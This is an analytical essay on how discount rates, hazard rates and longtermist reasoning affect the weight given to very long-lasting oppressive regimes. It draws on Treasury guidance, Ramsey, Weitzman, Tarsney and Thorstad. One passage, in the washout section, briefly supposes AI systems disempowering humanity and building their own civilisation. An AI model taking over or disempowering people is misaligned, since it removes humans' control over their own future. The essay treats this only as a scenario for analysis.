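Many economists would regard a regime that oppressed people for a trillion years as hardly worse than one that oppressed them for a thousand, because they discount, giving harms and benefits less weight the later they occur. If the weight shrinks at a constant rate ρ, a harm T years from now counts exp(−ρT) times as much as the same harm today. This is the survival formula with a discount rate in place of the hazard rate, so small yearly percentages again make a large difference over long periods.

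Suppose a regime does the same amount of harm every year forever. The table shows how much of the total discounted harm falls after 2100 and how much after the first thousand years.

| Discount rate | Share of harm after 74 years | Share of harm after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 48% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 37% |

Someone who ignored everything after 2100 would miss about a ninth of the harm at a 3% discount rate and nearly all of it at 0.1%. The right rate depends on why one discounts.

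### Three reasons to discount

Some people give later welfare less weight only because it is later, which is called pure time preference. Another reason to discount is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. A third is that a catastrophe might end civilisation before those people exist.

Economists combine time preference and rising wealth in a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

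r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the yearly discount rate for consumption, δ is pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the good that another pound does them, and if η is 2, it cuts that good to a quarter.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance for officials, sets δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%. It adds 1% for catastrophic risk, which covers unpredictable events such as natural disasters, giving a total discount rate of 3.5%. If consumption grew at 2% a year, people in 2100 would be about 4.3 times as rich as people now, and an extra pound would do them 23% as much good.

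The argument from wealth does not apply to most of what people fear from a locked-in regime. Prison does not harm a political prisoner less because the country has become richer. HM Treasury removes the wealth effect for health and life and discounts them at 1.5%, reasoning that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. The same seems true of a vote, or of freedom from torture.

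In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) prefer a different method that gives nearly the same result. They would put a price on health, let that price rise by about 2% a year as incomes grow, and then apply the ordinary discount rate. At the 3% they recommend, the net rate is about 1%. An analyst who had a price for political freedom could treat it the same way.

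The wealth effect does apply to lost income, but its direction depends on the regime. If a regime made people 1% poorer every year and η were 1, the wealth effect would be −1%, and later losses would count for more. If AI instead raised growth to 20% a year, the discount rate for money would exceed 20% while the boom lasted, but the loss of a vote in 2050 would matter as much as before.

A discount for the chance of human extinction applies to every kind of future harm, including oppression, because people who never exist cannot be oppressed. This chance is easy to count twice. If a hazard rate covers all the ways a regime could end, it already includes extinction, so the discount rate should leave extinction out.

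The horizon that matters also depends on whether the danger continues. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If that risk recurred every century and always meant extinction, humanity would last about 550 more years on average, and claims about millions of years would lose nearly all their weight. If the danger passed after this century, it would reduce the weight of all later harm by a sixth, but it would give no reason to care less about the millionth year than the thousandth.

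Pure time preference is the only one of the three that could justify steadily discounting the welfare or freedom of people who will certainly exist. Someone who thinks of rights as limits on what a government may do, rather than as benefits to add up, may see nothing to discount.

### When does extra duration stop mattering?

Let v be the harm a regime does in each year that it exists, h its hazard rate, and ρ the part of the discount rate that properly applies to that harm. The expected harm t years from now is v × exp(−ht), and discounting multiplies this by exp(−ρt). Adding up all the years gives

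∫ v exp(−(ρ + h)t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = v/(ρ + h).

The discount rate and the hazard rate add, so the larger one dominates the sum. The table gives the total harm in units of v, that is, in years of present harm.

| Discount rate | Hazard of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
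| 0.001% | 990 | 91,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

At a 1% discount rate, cutting the hazard from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the total by 10%, compared with a millionfold increase without discounting. As a rough rule, extra duration adds little to the total once the regime's average life is well beyond 1/ρ, which is 33 years at 3% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.001%, far below anything an economist would use for public spending, gives almost the same total for a billion years as for a trillion.

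The start date then matters more than the length. At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing an almost permanent regime by ten years reduces its harm by about 10%. Shortening its average length from a billion years to a thousand would reduce the harm by about as much. A discounter should therefore care a lot about Karnofsky's claim that lock-in could begin this century, and very little about whether "billions of years" is the right length.

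The formula assumes that the yearly harm stays constant. If the population living under the regime grew at a rate n, the total would be v/(ρ + h − n), and growth of 0.9% would turn a 1% discount rate into an effective 0.1%. Growth at that rate cannot last long relative to the timescales at issue, because 10,000 years of it would multiply the population by about 10³⁹.

### Should later welfare count for less?

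In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. But in a talk to a Cambridge discussion society three years earlier, he had said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued against pure time preference in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today. Parfit had argued earlier, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. People have less reason to act on remote effects when those effects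 are harder to predict, but that is a reason to discount for improbability rather than for time itself. Some predictions about the near future are less reliable than some about the far future, yet a fixed yearly rate discounts the far ones more.

The *Stern Review* (2006), the economist Nicholas Stern's report on climate change for the UK government, took almost the same position. Its δ of 0.1% a year reflects only the chance of human extinction.

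William Nordhaus objected that a rate this low leads to absurd results. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.1% of world consumption every year forever, starting in 2200. He calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, people today should give up 56% of a year's consumption to prevent it.

The example has the same structure as a mild lock-in that begins late and never ends. Stern set η at 1, which means that losing 0.1% of consumption harms the welfare of rich and poor people equally. The wealth effect therefore cancels out, and only δ limits the total. If δ were 1.5%, the figure Nordhaus then used in his own model, and everything else stayed the same, the sacrifice would fall from 56% to about 0.4%.

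Nordhaus chose his values so that his model would match the returns people earn on their savings, about 5.5% a year. He argued that a planner who ignores those returns may fund a climate project when investing the money elsewhere would do more for future people. This is a good argument about money, but it is harder to apply to a lock-in, because no investment fund could compensate people for a government that they can never remove and that might also control the fund.

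Market evidence also covers much shorter periods than the ones in question. The longest horizons come from property. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) compared freehold homes in the UK and Singapore with leasehold ones, which revert to the landlord after a fixed period of between 99 and 999 years. Buyers paid at least 10% less for a 100-year lease than for a similar freehold, which implies a discount rate below 2.6% for income more than a century away. But leases of more than 700 years cost about the same as freeholds, as the formula suggests they should.

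Another worry is that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. In 2007, Partha Dasgupta showed that in a simple economy with a 4% return, Stern's parameters would require the present generation to save 97.5% of its income. Raising η from 1 to 2 would halve that share without raising the rate of pure time preference. Cowen and Parfit argue that if such demands are excessive, we should limit the sacrifice rather than give future people less weight. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it would also permit us to impose enormous harm on later people for a trivial gain. The worry has less force for lock-in, because declining to set up a permanent regime might require very little sacrifice from the present generation.

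Partiality offers a more sympathetic defence of discounting. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps a generation may also care more about its children than about people living a thousand years later. Parfit objected that such partiality may justify giving our relatives extra benefits, but not inflicting grave harm on strangers. He also argued that it should level off, because nobody's claims shrink to nothing, however distant the relation. Andreas Mogensen answers these objections in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022). He finds that the approach's several apparent limitations mostly do not apply to decisions that concern the global community as a whole.

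Whether our concern for the future levels off makes an enormous difference to lock-in, because the duration of lock-in still matters if concern levels off anywhere above zero, however low. Suppose that concern halves with each generation of 30 years. That is an annual discount rate of 2.3%, and it makes everything after a few centuries negligible. Now suppose that concern falls in the same way but never drops below 1% of its original level. With an annual hazard of one in a billion, the harm after concern levels off would be worth about ten million years of present harm, while all the harm before then would be worth about 43 years.

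Expert opinion is divided but leans towards low rates. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. Their most common value for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%. Freeman and Groom keep the UK's figure at 0.5%, but note that good evidence about what society prefers is scarce. At 0.5%, a permanent harm counts as much as 200 years of undiscounted harm, and less than 1% of that total falls after the first thousand years. Even a small rate of pure time preference therefore gives very long horizons almost as little weight as a large rate does.

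### What if the right rate is uncertain?

Averaging over hazard rates made long survival more likely than the average hazard would suggest. Martin Weitzman found the same effect for discount rates in his 1998 paper *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. One has to average the weights that different rates give to a future year, not the rates themselves.

If the correct discount rate is equally likely to be 3% or 0.1%, the effective yearly rate starts at their average, 1.55%. By year 74, a 3% rate leaves the future with so little weight that this case hardly affects the average, and the effective rate has fallen to 0.4%. By year 200 it is 0.11%.

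In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what discount rate they would use for climate policy. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If we treat this spread as uncertainty about the true rate and fit a gamma distribution, as he did, the present value of a constant harm divides over time as follows.

| Discount rate | Share of harm after 74 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years |
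|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 4% | 5% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Spread of answers averaging 4% | 47% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Known to be 1.55% | 32% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Even odds on 3% and 0.1% | 90% | 36% | Practically zero |

Uncertainty about the discount rate restores a good deal of weight to centuries and some to millennia, but little to millions of years unless the rate could be extremely close to zero. If the rate has a 1% chance of being exactly zero and a 99% chance of being 1%, cutting a regime's annual chance of ending from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises its expected harm from 100 years' worth to ten million. Nearly all of that increase comes from the 1% chance of a zero rate.

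Weitzman was concerned with factual uncertainty about the future return on investment, but averaging over moral views is more controversial. The calculation compares the two views by assuming that a year of harm today is equally bad on both, and someone who rejects pure time preference need not accept that assumption. Others would rather act on the view they find most plausible than let an unlikely one determine the result.

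In 2004 Christian Gollier objected to the averaging itself. He pointed out that averaging the future value of an investment made today, instead of the present value of a future benefit, makes the effective rate rise towards the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). They showed that both methods give an effective rate that declines towards the lowest possible rate once the calculation accounts for how people would adjust their saving to each rate.

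The decline also requires lasting uncertainty. If a coin toss each year set that year's rate at 3% or 0.1%, the high and low rates would even out and the effective rate would stay near 1.5% forever. Freeman and Groom tested this on UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too short-lived to lower the rate much. Only the possibility of a lasting change, such as a long period of low growth, lowered it substantially, by about 0.75 percentage points over a century and little more after that.

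That decline comes from uncertainty about how rich future people will be, so it is part of the wealth effect. It is a reason to discount distant money at a lower rate, but it doesn't affect the discount rate for freedom or welfare, because the wealth effect doesn't apply to them.

### Official rules

Governments need a discount rate whether or not philosophers agree on one, and Britain and the United States have both changed their rules recently. Until this autumn, the Green Book, the UK's manual for appraising public projects and policies, used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the government has cut the headline rate to 3% and will revisit it every five years. The review had also proposed 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. Ministers accepted 15 of its 23 recommendations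 in full and five in part, but the announcement does not give rates for later years.

Neither schedule sets a standard rate for effects after year 125. The February guidance from HM Treasury gives later rates only for a test that leaves out pure time preference, and these fall to 0.86% after year 300. For effects after year 125, the review recommends "explicit welfare analysis", in which officials estimate the effects on people's wellbeing directly. Freeman and Groom explain that results this far ahead are hypersensitive to small errors in the rate. An error of half a percentage point changes the weight of a harm in year 100 by a factor of 1.6, and the weight of a harm in year 1,000 by a factor of nearly 150.

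In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision replaced them with a 2% rate that, according to the National Law Review, falls gradually to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision in early 2025 and brought back the 2003 text, as the environmental data group EDGI explains in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. That April, the White House budget director also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes, and reinstated the 1992 version, which uses 7% as its main rate (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

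The restored Circular A-4 sets no fixed end year. It asks agencies to look far enough ahead to include all significant effects, and lets them test a lower positive discount rate when a rule affects later generations. But a 7% rate acts as a cut-off in practice, because less than 1% of the present value of a constant annual harm comes from the years after 2100.

The next table applies these rules to a harm that stays the same every year. The last column extends the final rate in each schedule indefinitely, which the UK rules provide for only in the Treasury's test without pure time preference.

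| Rule | Weight of harm in year 125 | Value of 125 years of harm | Value of endless harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard rates, February 2026 | 2.7% | 29.8 years' worth | 30.9 |
| UK test without pure time preference, February 2026 | 4.6% | 34.5 | 37.6 |
| UK health rates, February 2026 | 21% | 59.7 | 79.4 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 4.5% | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 28% | 64.1 | 101.6 |
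| US Circular A-4 (2003), at 3% | 2.5% | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| US Circular A-4 (2003), at 7% | 0.02% | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Under all these rules, an eternity of oppression would count for about as much as a century of present oppression, or less. Ignoring harm after year 125 makes little difference at the standard rates, because discounting has already removed almost all of it. At the health rates, which most closely match a loss of freedom, ignoring it cuts the total by a quarter.

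HM Treasury gives a philosophical reason for the test without pure time preference, citing the *Stern Review*'s conclusion that such preference is indefensible where a decision would irreversibly transfer significant wealth from the future to the present. Under the February guidance, officials should therefore repeat any appraisal that looks more than 50 years ahead with pure time preference (δ) set to zero. This raises the present value of a harm that never ends only from 31 to 38 years' worth of that harm, because the discount rate still includes the wealth effect and the allowance for catastrophe. Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing the test. They would show ministers the undiscounted effects over time and let ministers discuss fairness between generations separately.

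Preventing a lock-in might qualify for the review's lower "social insurance" rates. These apply to measures, such as pandemic preparations, that protect society against severe shocks and bring the greatest benefits when the economy is doing badly. Preventing a regime that would ruin its country would meet these conditions, but preventing a rich and stable dictatorship would not, although the dictatorship might last much longer.

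Freeman and Groom do mention lock-in once, alongside extinction, as an irreversible outcome that standard discounting handles badly. They don't define the term, and they recommend a "real options" approach, which puts a value on keeping a choice open. Imagine a permanent constitution that is equally likely to do good or harm, by the same amount v each year. Adopting it now has an expected value of zero. If waiting 50 years would reveal which kind it is, the government could adopt it then only if it were good, and the expected value of waiting would be

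½ × (v/ρ) × exp(−50ρ).

This comes to about 4 years' worth of benefit at a discount rate of 3%, 30 at 1% and 476 at 0.1%. Waiting is better at every rate, which a simple comparison of good and bad outcomes would not show. But how much a government should be willing to give up to wait depends on the discount rate.

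## How do longtermist stakes depend on how long a lock-in lasts?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main determinant of what we ought to do now. Its defenders usually give a year of suffering the same weight whenever it occurs, so no discount rate shrinks the later years of a lock-in. The total harm that a bad regime does is then

harm per person per year × number of people × number of years.

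Suppose a regime makes life a tenth worse for each of 8 billion people. Every year they lose the equivalent of 800 million years of healthy life, which health economists call quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. The total loss is 800 billion QALYs over a thousand years and 800 billion billion over a trillion years.

Nobody knows how long a lock-in would last, so longtermists multiply each possible duration by its probability and add up the results. A 10% chance of a 1,000-year lock-in contributes 100 expected years, while a one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-year lock-in contributes 10 million. The table shows the beliefs of someone who thinks a new regime will most likely last 50 years.

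| Duration | Probability | Expected years contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | About 90% | 45 |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 100 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million |

This person's expected duration is about 10 million years. Without the possibility in the last row, which they consider extremely unlikely, it would be about 1,145 years.

Long durations need not dominate to this extent. Under the exponential spread of hazard rates used earlier, with an average of 0.1% a year, the regime's expected time in power is about 690 years within the first thousand, 6,900 within the first million and 20,700 within the first trillion. Raising the maximum duration from a million years to a trillion therefore only triples the stakes. How much long durations matter depends on whether the probability of lasting falls faster or more slowly than the duration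 grows.

### Do effects wash out?

Later events might erase whatever difference we make, in which case long durations would add nothing to the stakes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill treats this as one of the most common objections to trying to improve the quality of the long-term future. People who raise it often make an exception for human extinction, whose effects they expect to last. MacAskill replies that the effects of AGI-enforced institutions, immortal rulers and the settlement of space could last about as long as those of extinction.

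He also argues that extinction is less distinctive than it looks, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. Together, these estimates imply at most about a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. If the replacements would on average be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

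Valuing it more highly than that requires believing that human civilisation would be better than its replacements. That is a prediction about the quality of life in the distant future, and according to the objection, we can't make such predictions. AI takeover raises the same difficulty, because AI systems that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow predictions about whether that civilisation would be worse than ours while ruling out predictions about whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

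This is a good argument against making exceptions only for extinction and AI takeover, but a thorough sceptic can accept it and make no exceptions. Schwitzgebel does so for very long horizons in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that we cannot be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now.

One of Schwitzgebel's arguments is that we have no idea which actions would help. Suppose that a nuclear war had a 5% chance of destroying humanity but would frighten any survivors into taking more care. If their risk of extinction fell from 2% to 1.9% per century, humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14%. He thinks that people can easily invent such stories in favour of almost anything, and have no good way to rank them.

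A lock-in would make the distant future easier to predict, because the regime would keep doing what its founders designed it to do. We would still have to know which of our actions make a bad regime less likely and what would arise instead. Schwitzgebel's conclusion doesn't apply to shorter horizons, and he supports efforts to improve the next several hundred years.

Another of his arguments starts from the possibility that every action has infinitely many good and bad effects. If there is any chance of this, the expected total value of an action's effects is undefined, whether the action is giving to charity or burning down a neighbour's house. This problem affects undiscounted sums in general and would remain even if every lock-in were short.

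### How long would a difference have to last?

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quantifies the objection. He imagines an organisation with $1 million to spend. It could pay for public health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would produce about 10,000 QALYs, or it could try to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example by funding research on new pathogens. To keep the comparison simple, he assumes that the second option's only effect is to raise the probability that civilisation still exists in a thousand years, and that it does no good before then.

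He calls this increase p and sets it very low. He thinks humanity could raise its chances of survival by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The difference then lasts until an "exogenous nullifying event", which leaves the world in the same state whichever grant the organisation chose. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, a new intelligent species or settlers from another star could take its place. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the difference remains after t years is exp(−rt). This is the survival formula again, except that r also includes ways the good outcome could have come about anyway.

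In Tarsney's steady state model, people never leave the solar system, and civilisation produces 6 billion QALYs a year, roughly as it does today. The expected value of the grant is

p × v × ∫ exp(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = 500 million years,

where v is the 6 billion QALYs. The first year contributes only 0.00012 QALYs. To reach the 10,000 QALYs of the health programmes, the difference has to last about 83 million years on average, so r must be below about 0.000000012 a year.

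In the cubic growth model, people begin settling other stars after the first thousand years, expanding in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so later years are worth far more than early ones. Under this model, the grant has a higher expected value than the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1 in 7,400. The table gives the grant's expected value as a multiple of the health programmes' expected value.

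| Rate of nullifying events per year | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

For a civilisation that stays on Earth, the threshold of 0.000000012 is very demanding. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving here might exceed it. But the threshold depends heavily on p, which he deliberately set at a value unfavourable to longtermism. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as today, the grant would be the better option at any r below about 0.006. The average duration required would fall from 83 million years to about 170 years.

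Even when the grant has a much higher expected value than the alternative, most of that value may come fairly early. In the cubic growth model with r at 1 in 100,000, about 99% of the expected value arises within the first million years. Tarsney therefore tentatively suggests that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. This suggestion depends on r, and he sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that a difference would last until the stars burn out.

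### What changes if the aim is to protect values?

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney uses extinction as his example because it is easy to quantify, but he notes that the model also applies to political institutions and moral values. If a project tries to protect liberal values, a coup or a change in public opinion could nullify its success, and a later reform movement could nullify its failure. Tarsney expects r, the rate of such nullifying events, to be significantly higher here than for extinction, because people can undo a reform more easily, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails.

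If r is ten times as high for values as for survival, the benefits of protecting values last a tenth as long. In the steady state model, a project to protect values would then need ten times as much influence to be worth as much as one to protect survival. In the cubic growth model, it would need about 10,000 times as much over much of the model's range.

Tarsney's reason applies well to ordinary reforms but less well to an AI-enforced constitution, whose makers would design it to resist both coups and changes of opinion. Whether r is higher for values therefore depends on whether such a constitution is feasible. Tarsney allows that some features of institutions or values may be subject to strong lock-in, but adds that we may understand societies too poorly to identify those features while we can still influence them.

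The model also implies that preventing a very long dictatorship may be worth much less than its length suggests. Let b be the yearly chance that the dictatorship would end if it took power, and let a be the yearly chance that a free society will fall into an equally bad one. The difference between the two histories disappears at the combined rate a + b, so it lasts on average for

1/(a + b) years.

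If the dictatorship would last a billion years on average, its annual chance of ending, b, is one in a billion. But if a free society's annual chance of producing another such regime, a, is 0.1%, stopping the first one gains only about a thousand years of freedom. Reducing a to one in a million would raise the gain to about a million years.

The value of stopping a particular dictator therefore depends on how well the free society can protect itself afterwards. Karnofsky similarly worries that a society that avoids lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, whereas one that chooses lock-in for even a few years might never get out. A longtermist who expects many such chances should put less effort into stopping one would-be dictator and more into laws, treaties or technical safeguards that would stop many later ones.

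The calculation assumes that every later lock-in would be as bad as the first. If societies become wiser, a delay of a thousand years could be worth far more than a thousand years of freedom, because it could replace a terrible permanent regime with a good one. But a delay could also replace a good permanent regime with a terrible one.

### What if the regime spreads through space?

If a lock-in has a constant yearly hazard k, the expected number of complete years it lasts is

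(1 − k) + (1 − k)² + (1 − k)³ + … = 1/k − 1.

If k is one in a million, this comes to 999,999 years, one year less than the 1/h used earlier.

Any figure for k is a guess. Telephone and computer networks are designed to work 99.999% of the time, which might suggest a k of about 1 in 100,000. But that target concerns temporary outages, and a network that meets it could still be obsolete in 50 years. AI systems might be many orders of magnitude better than people at preventing disasters, so k could be as low as one in a trillion. The expected duration would then be between 100,000 and a trillion years.

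Greater intelligence won't necessarily make every lock-in last longer. It should help a regime avoid accidents and defeat rivals, but it could also lead the regime to drop a practice that no longer served its purposes. For example, people might end factory farming because a new technology made it unnecessary. Similarly, an AI system might run simulations that contain suffering to learn something, then stop when it found a better method. The system and its goals would persist, but the suffering that made the lock-in bad would end. A regime that caused suffering for its own sake would have no such reason to stop.

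Space travel increases the number of people, or other beings, that a regime affects. If it expands in all directions at a constant speed u, after t years it occupies a sphere with a volume of (4/3)πu³t³. Suppose that the harm it does each year is proportional to this volume. The expected total, measured in units of volume multiplied by years, is

∫ (4/3)πu³t³ exp(−kt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 8πu³/k⁴.

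Total harm is inversely proportional to the fourth power of k. One power comes from the regime lasting longer, and the other three come from the extra volume it has time to reach. Doubling k halves the average duration but cuts total harm to a sixteenth. As k ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a trillion, the average duration varies by a factor of ten million and total harm, under this formula, by a factor of 10²⁸.

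This also gives unusually long-lived regimes more influence on the total. About 5% of regimes last at least three times the average duration, yet about 65% of the expected harm occurs after that point. Uncertainty about k also matters more. A one-in-a-thousand chance that k is ten times lower than one's best guess would contribute ten times as much to the total as the best guess.

The formula eventually overestimates the total, because stars are far more densely packed in our galaxy than in the space around it, and a growing civilisation runs short of new stars once it has settled the Milky Way. In Tarsney's results, reducing r from one in a million to one in ten million raises the total only about 30 times, rather than the 10,000 times the formula predicts. Over billions of years, the expansion of the universe also slows the growth. The factor of 10²⁸ is therefore much too large, but a small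 change in k can still matter far more for an expanding regime than for one that does not expand.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the safest way to make a regime last might be to keep it small and unchanging, but size can matter more than stability when the stakes are summed over everyone affected. In Tarsney's results, the expected value with cubic growth and r at 1 in 100,000 is about 7,000 times that of an Earth-bound civilisation with r at 1 in a billion. If harm grew in the same way, a longtermist should worry much more about a moderately stable regime that expands than about an extremely stable one that never leaves Earth.

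### Can we ignore tiny probabilities?

Tarsney replaces his single best guesses with estimates that give small probabilities to much more favourable values. He gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to large-scale space settlement and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million. These two assumptions alone make the extinction grant worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that computers powered by the stars run happy digital minds equivalent to 10²⁵ human lives around each star. Together with a small chance of faster space travel, this raises the multiple to at least 160 billion.

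Nearly all of that figure depends on a combination of space settlement, a very low r and digital minds, which has a probability of one in a trillion. The grant must also make the difference between survival and extinction, which has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the chance of both is about 2 in 10²⁶.

Tarsney is uneasy about decisions that depend on such small probabilities. Philosophers call these decisions "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Tarsney measures how Pascalian a choice is by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and checking how much he has to remove before the recommendation changes. On pessimistic assumptions, the case for the extinction grant might depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. If p were 10⁻⁷ and the favourable assumptions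 were each more likely than not, reversing the recommendation might require ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻⁸ or more.

Ignoring tiny probabilities greatly reduces the expected duration when most of it comes from speculation about an extremely stable regime, as it does for the person in the first table. If they disregard anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, the trillion-year case disappears and their expected duration falls from 10 million years to 1,145. The rule has little effect when there is good evidence that a regime's hazard rate is low. If such a regime would last a billion years on average, ignoring the longest-lasting one-in-a-billion share of outcomes rules out only durations of more than about 21 billion years, which hardly changes the expected duration.

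It also matters who is deciding whether to ignore a small probability. Under almost any rule for ignoring small probabilities, a change of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ would be small enough to ignore, but Tarsney derived that figure by assuming that humanity as a whole could raise its chances by one percentage point. If each donor ignored their own contribution, everyone could end up neglecting a danger that they could substantially reduce together. There is no agreed rule, and Tarsney's own proposal depends on how uncertain we are about value that our choices do not affect. He considers the extinction grant a borderline case.

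### Does value have an upper limit?

There may be a limit to how bad a lock-in can be, beyond which lasting longer does not make it worse. Suppose that limit is equivalent to a million years of the regime's present harm. The trillion-year case in the first table would then contribute 10 years instead of 10 million, and the expected harm would be equivalent to about 1,155 years. Extremely long but improbable lock-ins could no longer dominate the sum.

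Unlike a discount rate, the limit depends on how much harm has already occurred, not on the date. But it also has a disturbing consequence, because once a regime had oppressed people for a million years, oppressing the next generation would add nothing to the total. A gentler version would let each additional year add a little less than the last, but always something. Later victims would still matter less than earlier ones, even if they suffered just as much.

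The limit also has to fall in the right range to make a difference. A limit equivalent to a trillion trillion years of present harm would leave the table almost unchanged. There is no obvious principle for choosing one figure over another.

### Does continuing danger limit the stakes?

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should value reducing that danger less than they usually do. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value v, and each carries the same risk of extinction R. The expected value of the future is

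v(1 − R) + v(1 − R)² + … = v(1 − R)/R.

If R is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by fR, and survival is worth v/R, counting this century and everything expected to follow. The reduction is therefore worth fv, which does not depend on R. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, because the next century carries the same risk.

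*High risk, low reward* also considers futures in which later centuries are worth more. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries at their present value.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
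| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | About 5 million |

Growth in value helps much more when the risk is low. Reducing the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much when the risk is high. For example, if every century has the same value and a 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries would be worth less than the present century.

Thorstad thinks the best way to rescue the usual view is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity will be far safer if it survives the next few centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% for three centuries and then dropped to 0.01%, under his formula the future would be worth about 5,100 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, it would be worth only about four, because humanity would almost certainly not survive until the safe period. He considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Tarsney also doubts that the risk will necessarily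 fall, because a hundred years ago hardly anyone could have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us today.

A lock-in cannot outlast the civilisation it governs, so continuing danger also limits its duration. But a regime that lasted a million years would have to eliminate most of that danger. The surveillance and AI enforcement that protected it from rebels might also stop people from releasing an engineered virus. Anyone who expects a very long lock-in is therefore predicting that at least one kind of society can end the time of perils. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils hypothesis count against that prediction.

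Suppose a free society faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, while a dictatorship would reduce the risk to 0.01% but make each century worth a tenth as much. The free society's future would be worth four centuries like the present one, and the dictatorship's about 1,000. An undiscounted sum would therefore favour the dictatorship, which is an uncomfortable result.

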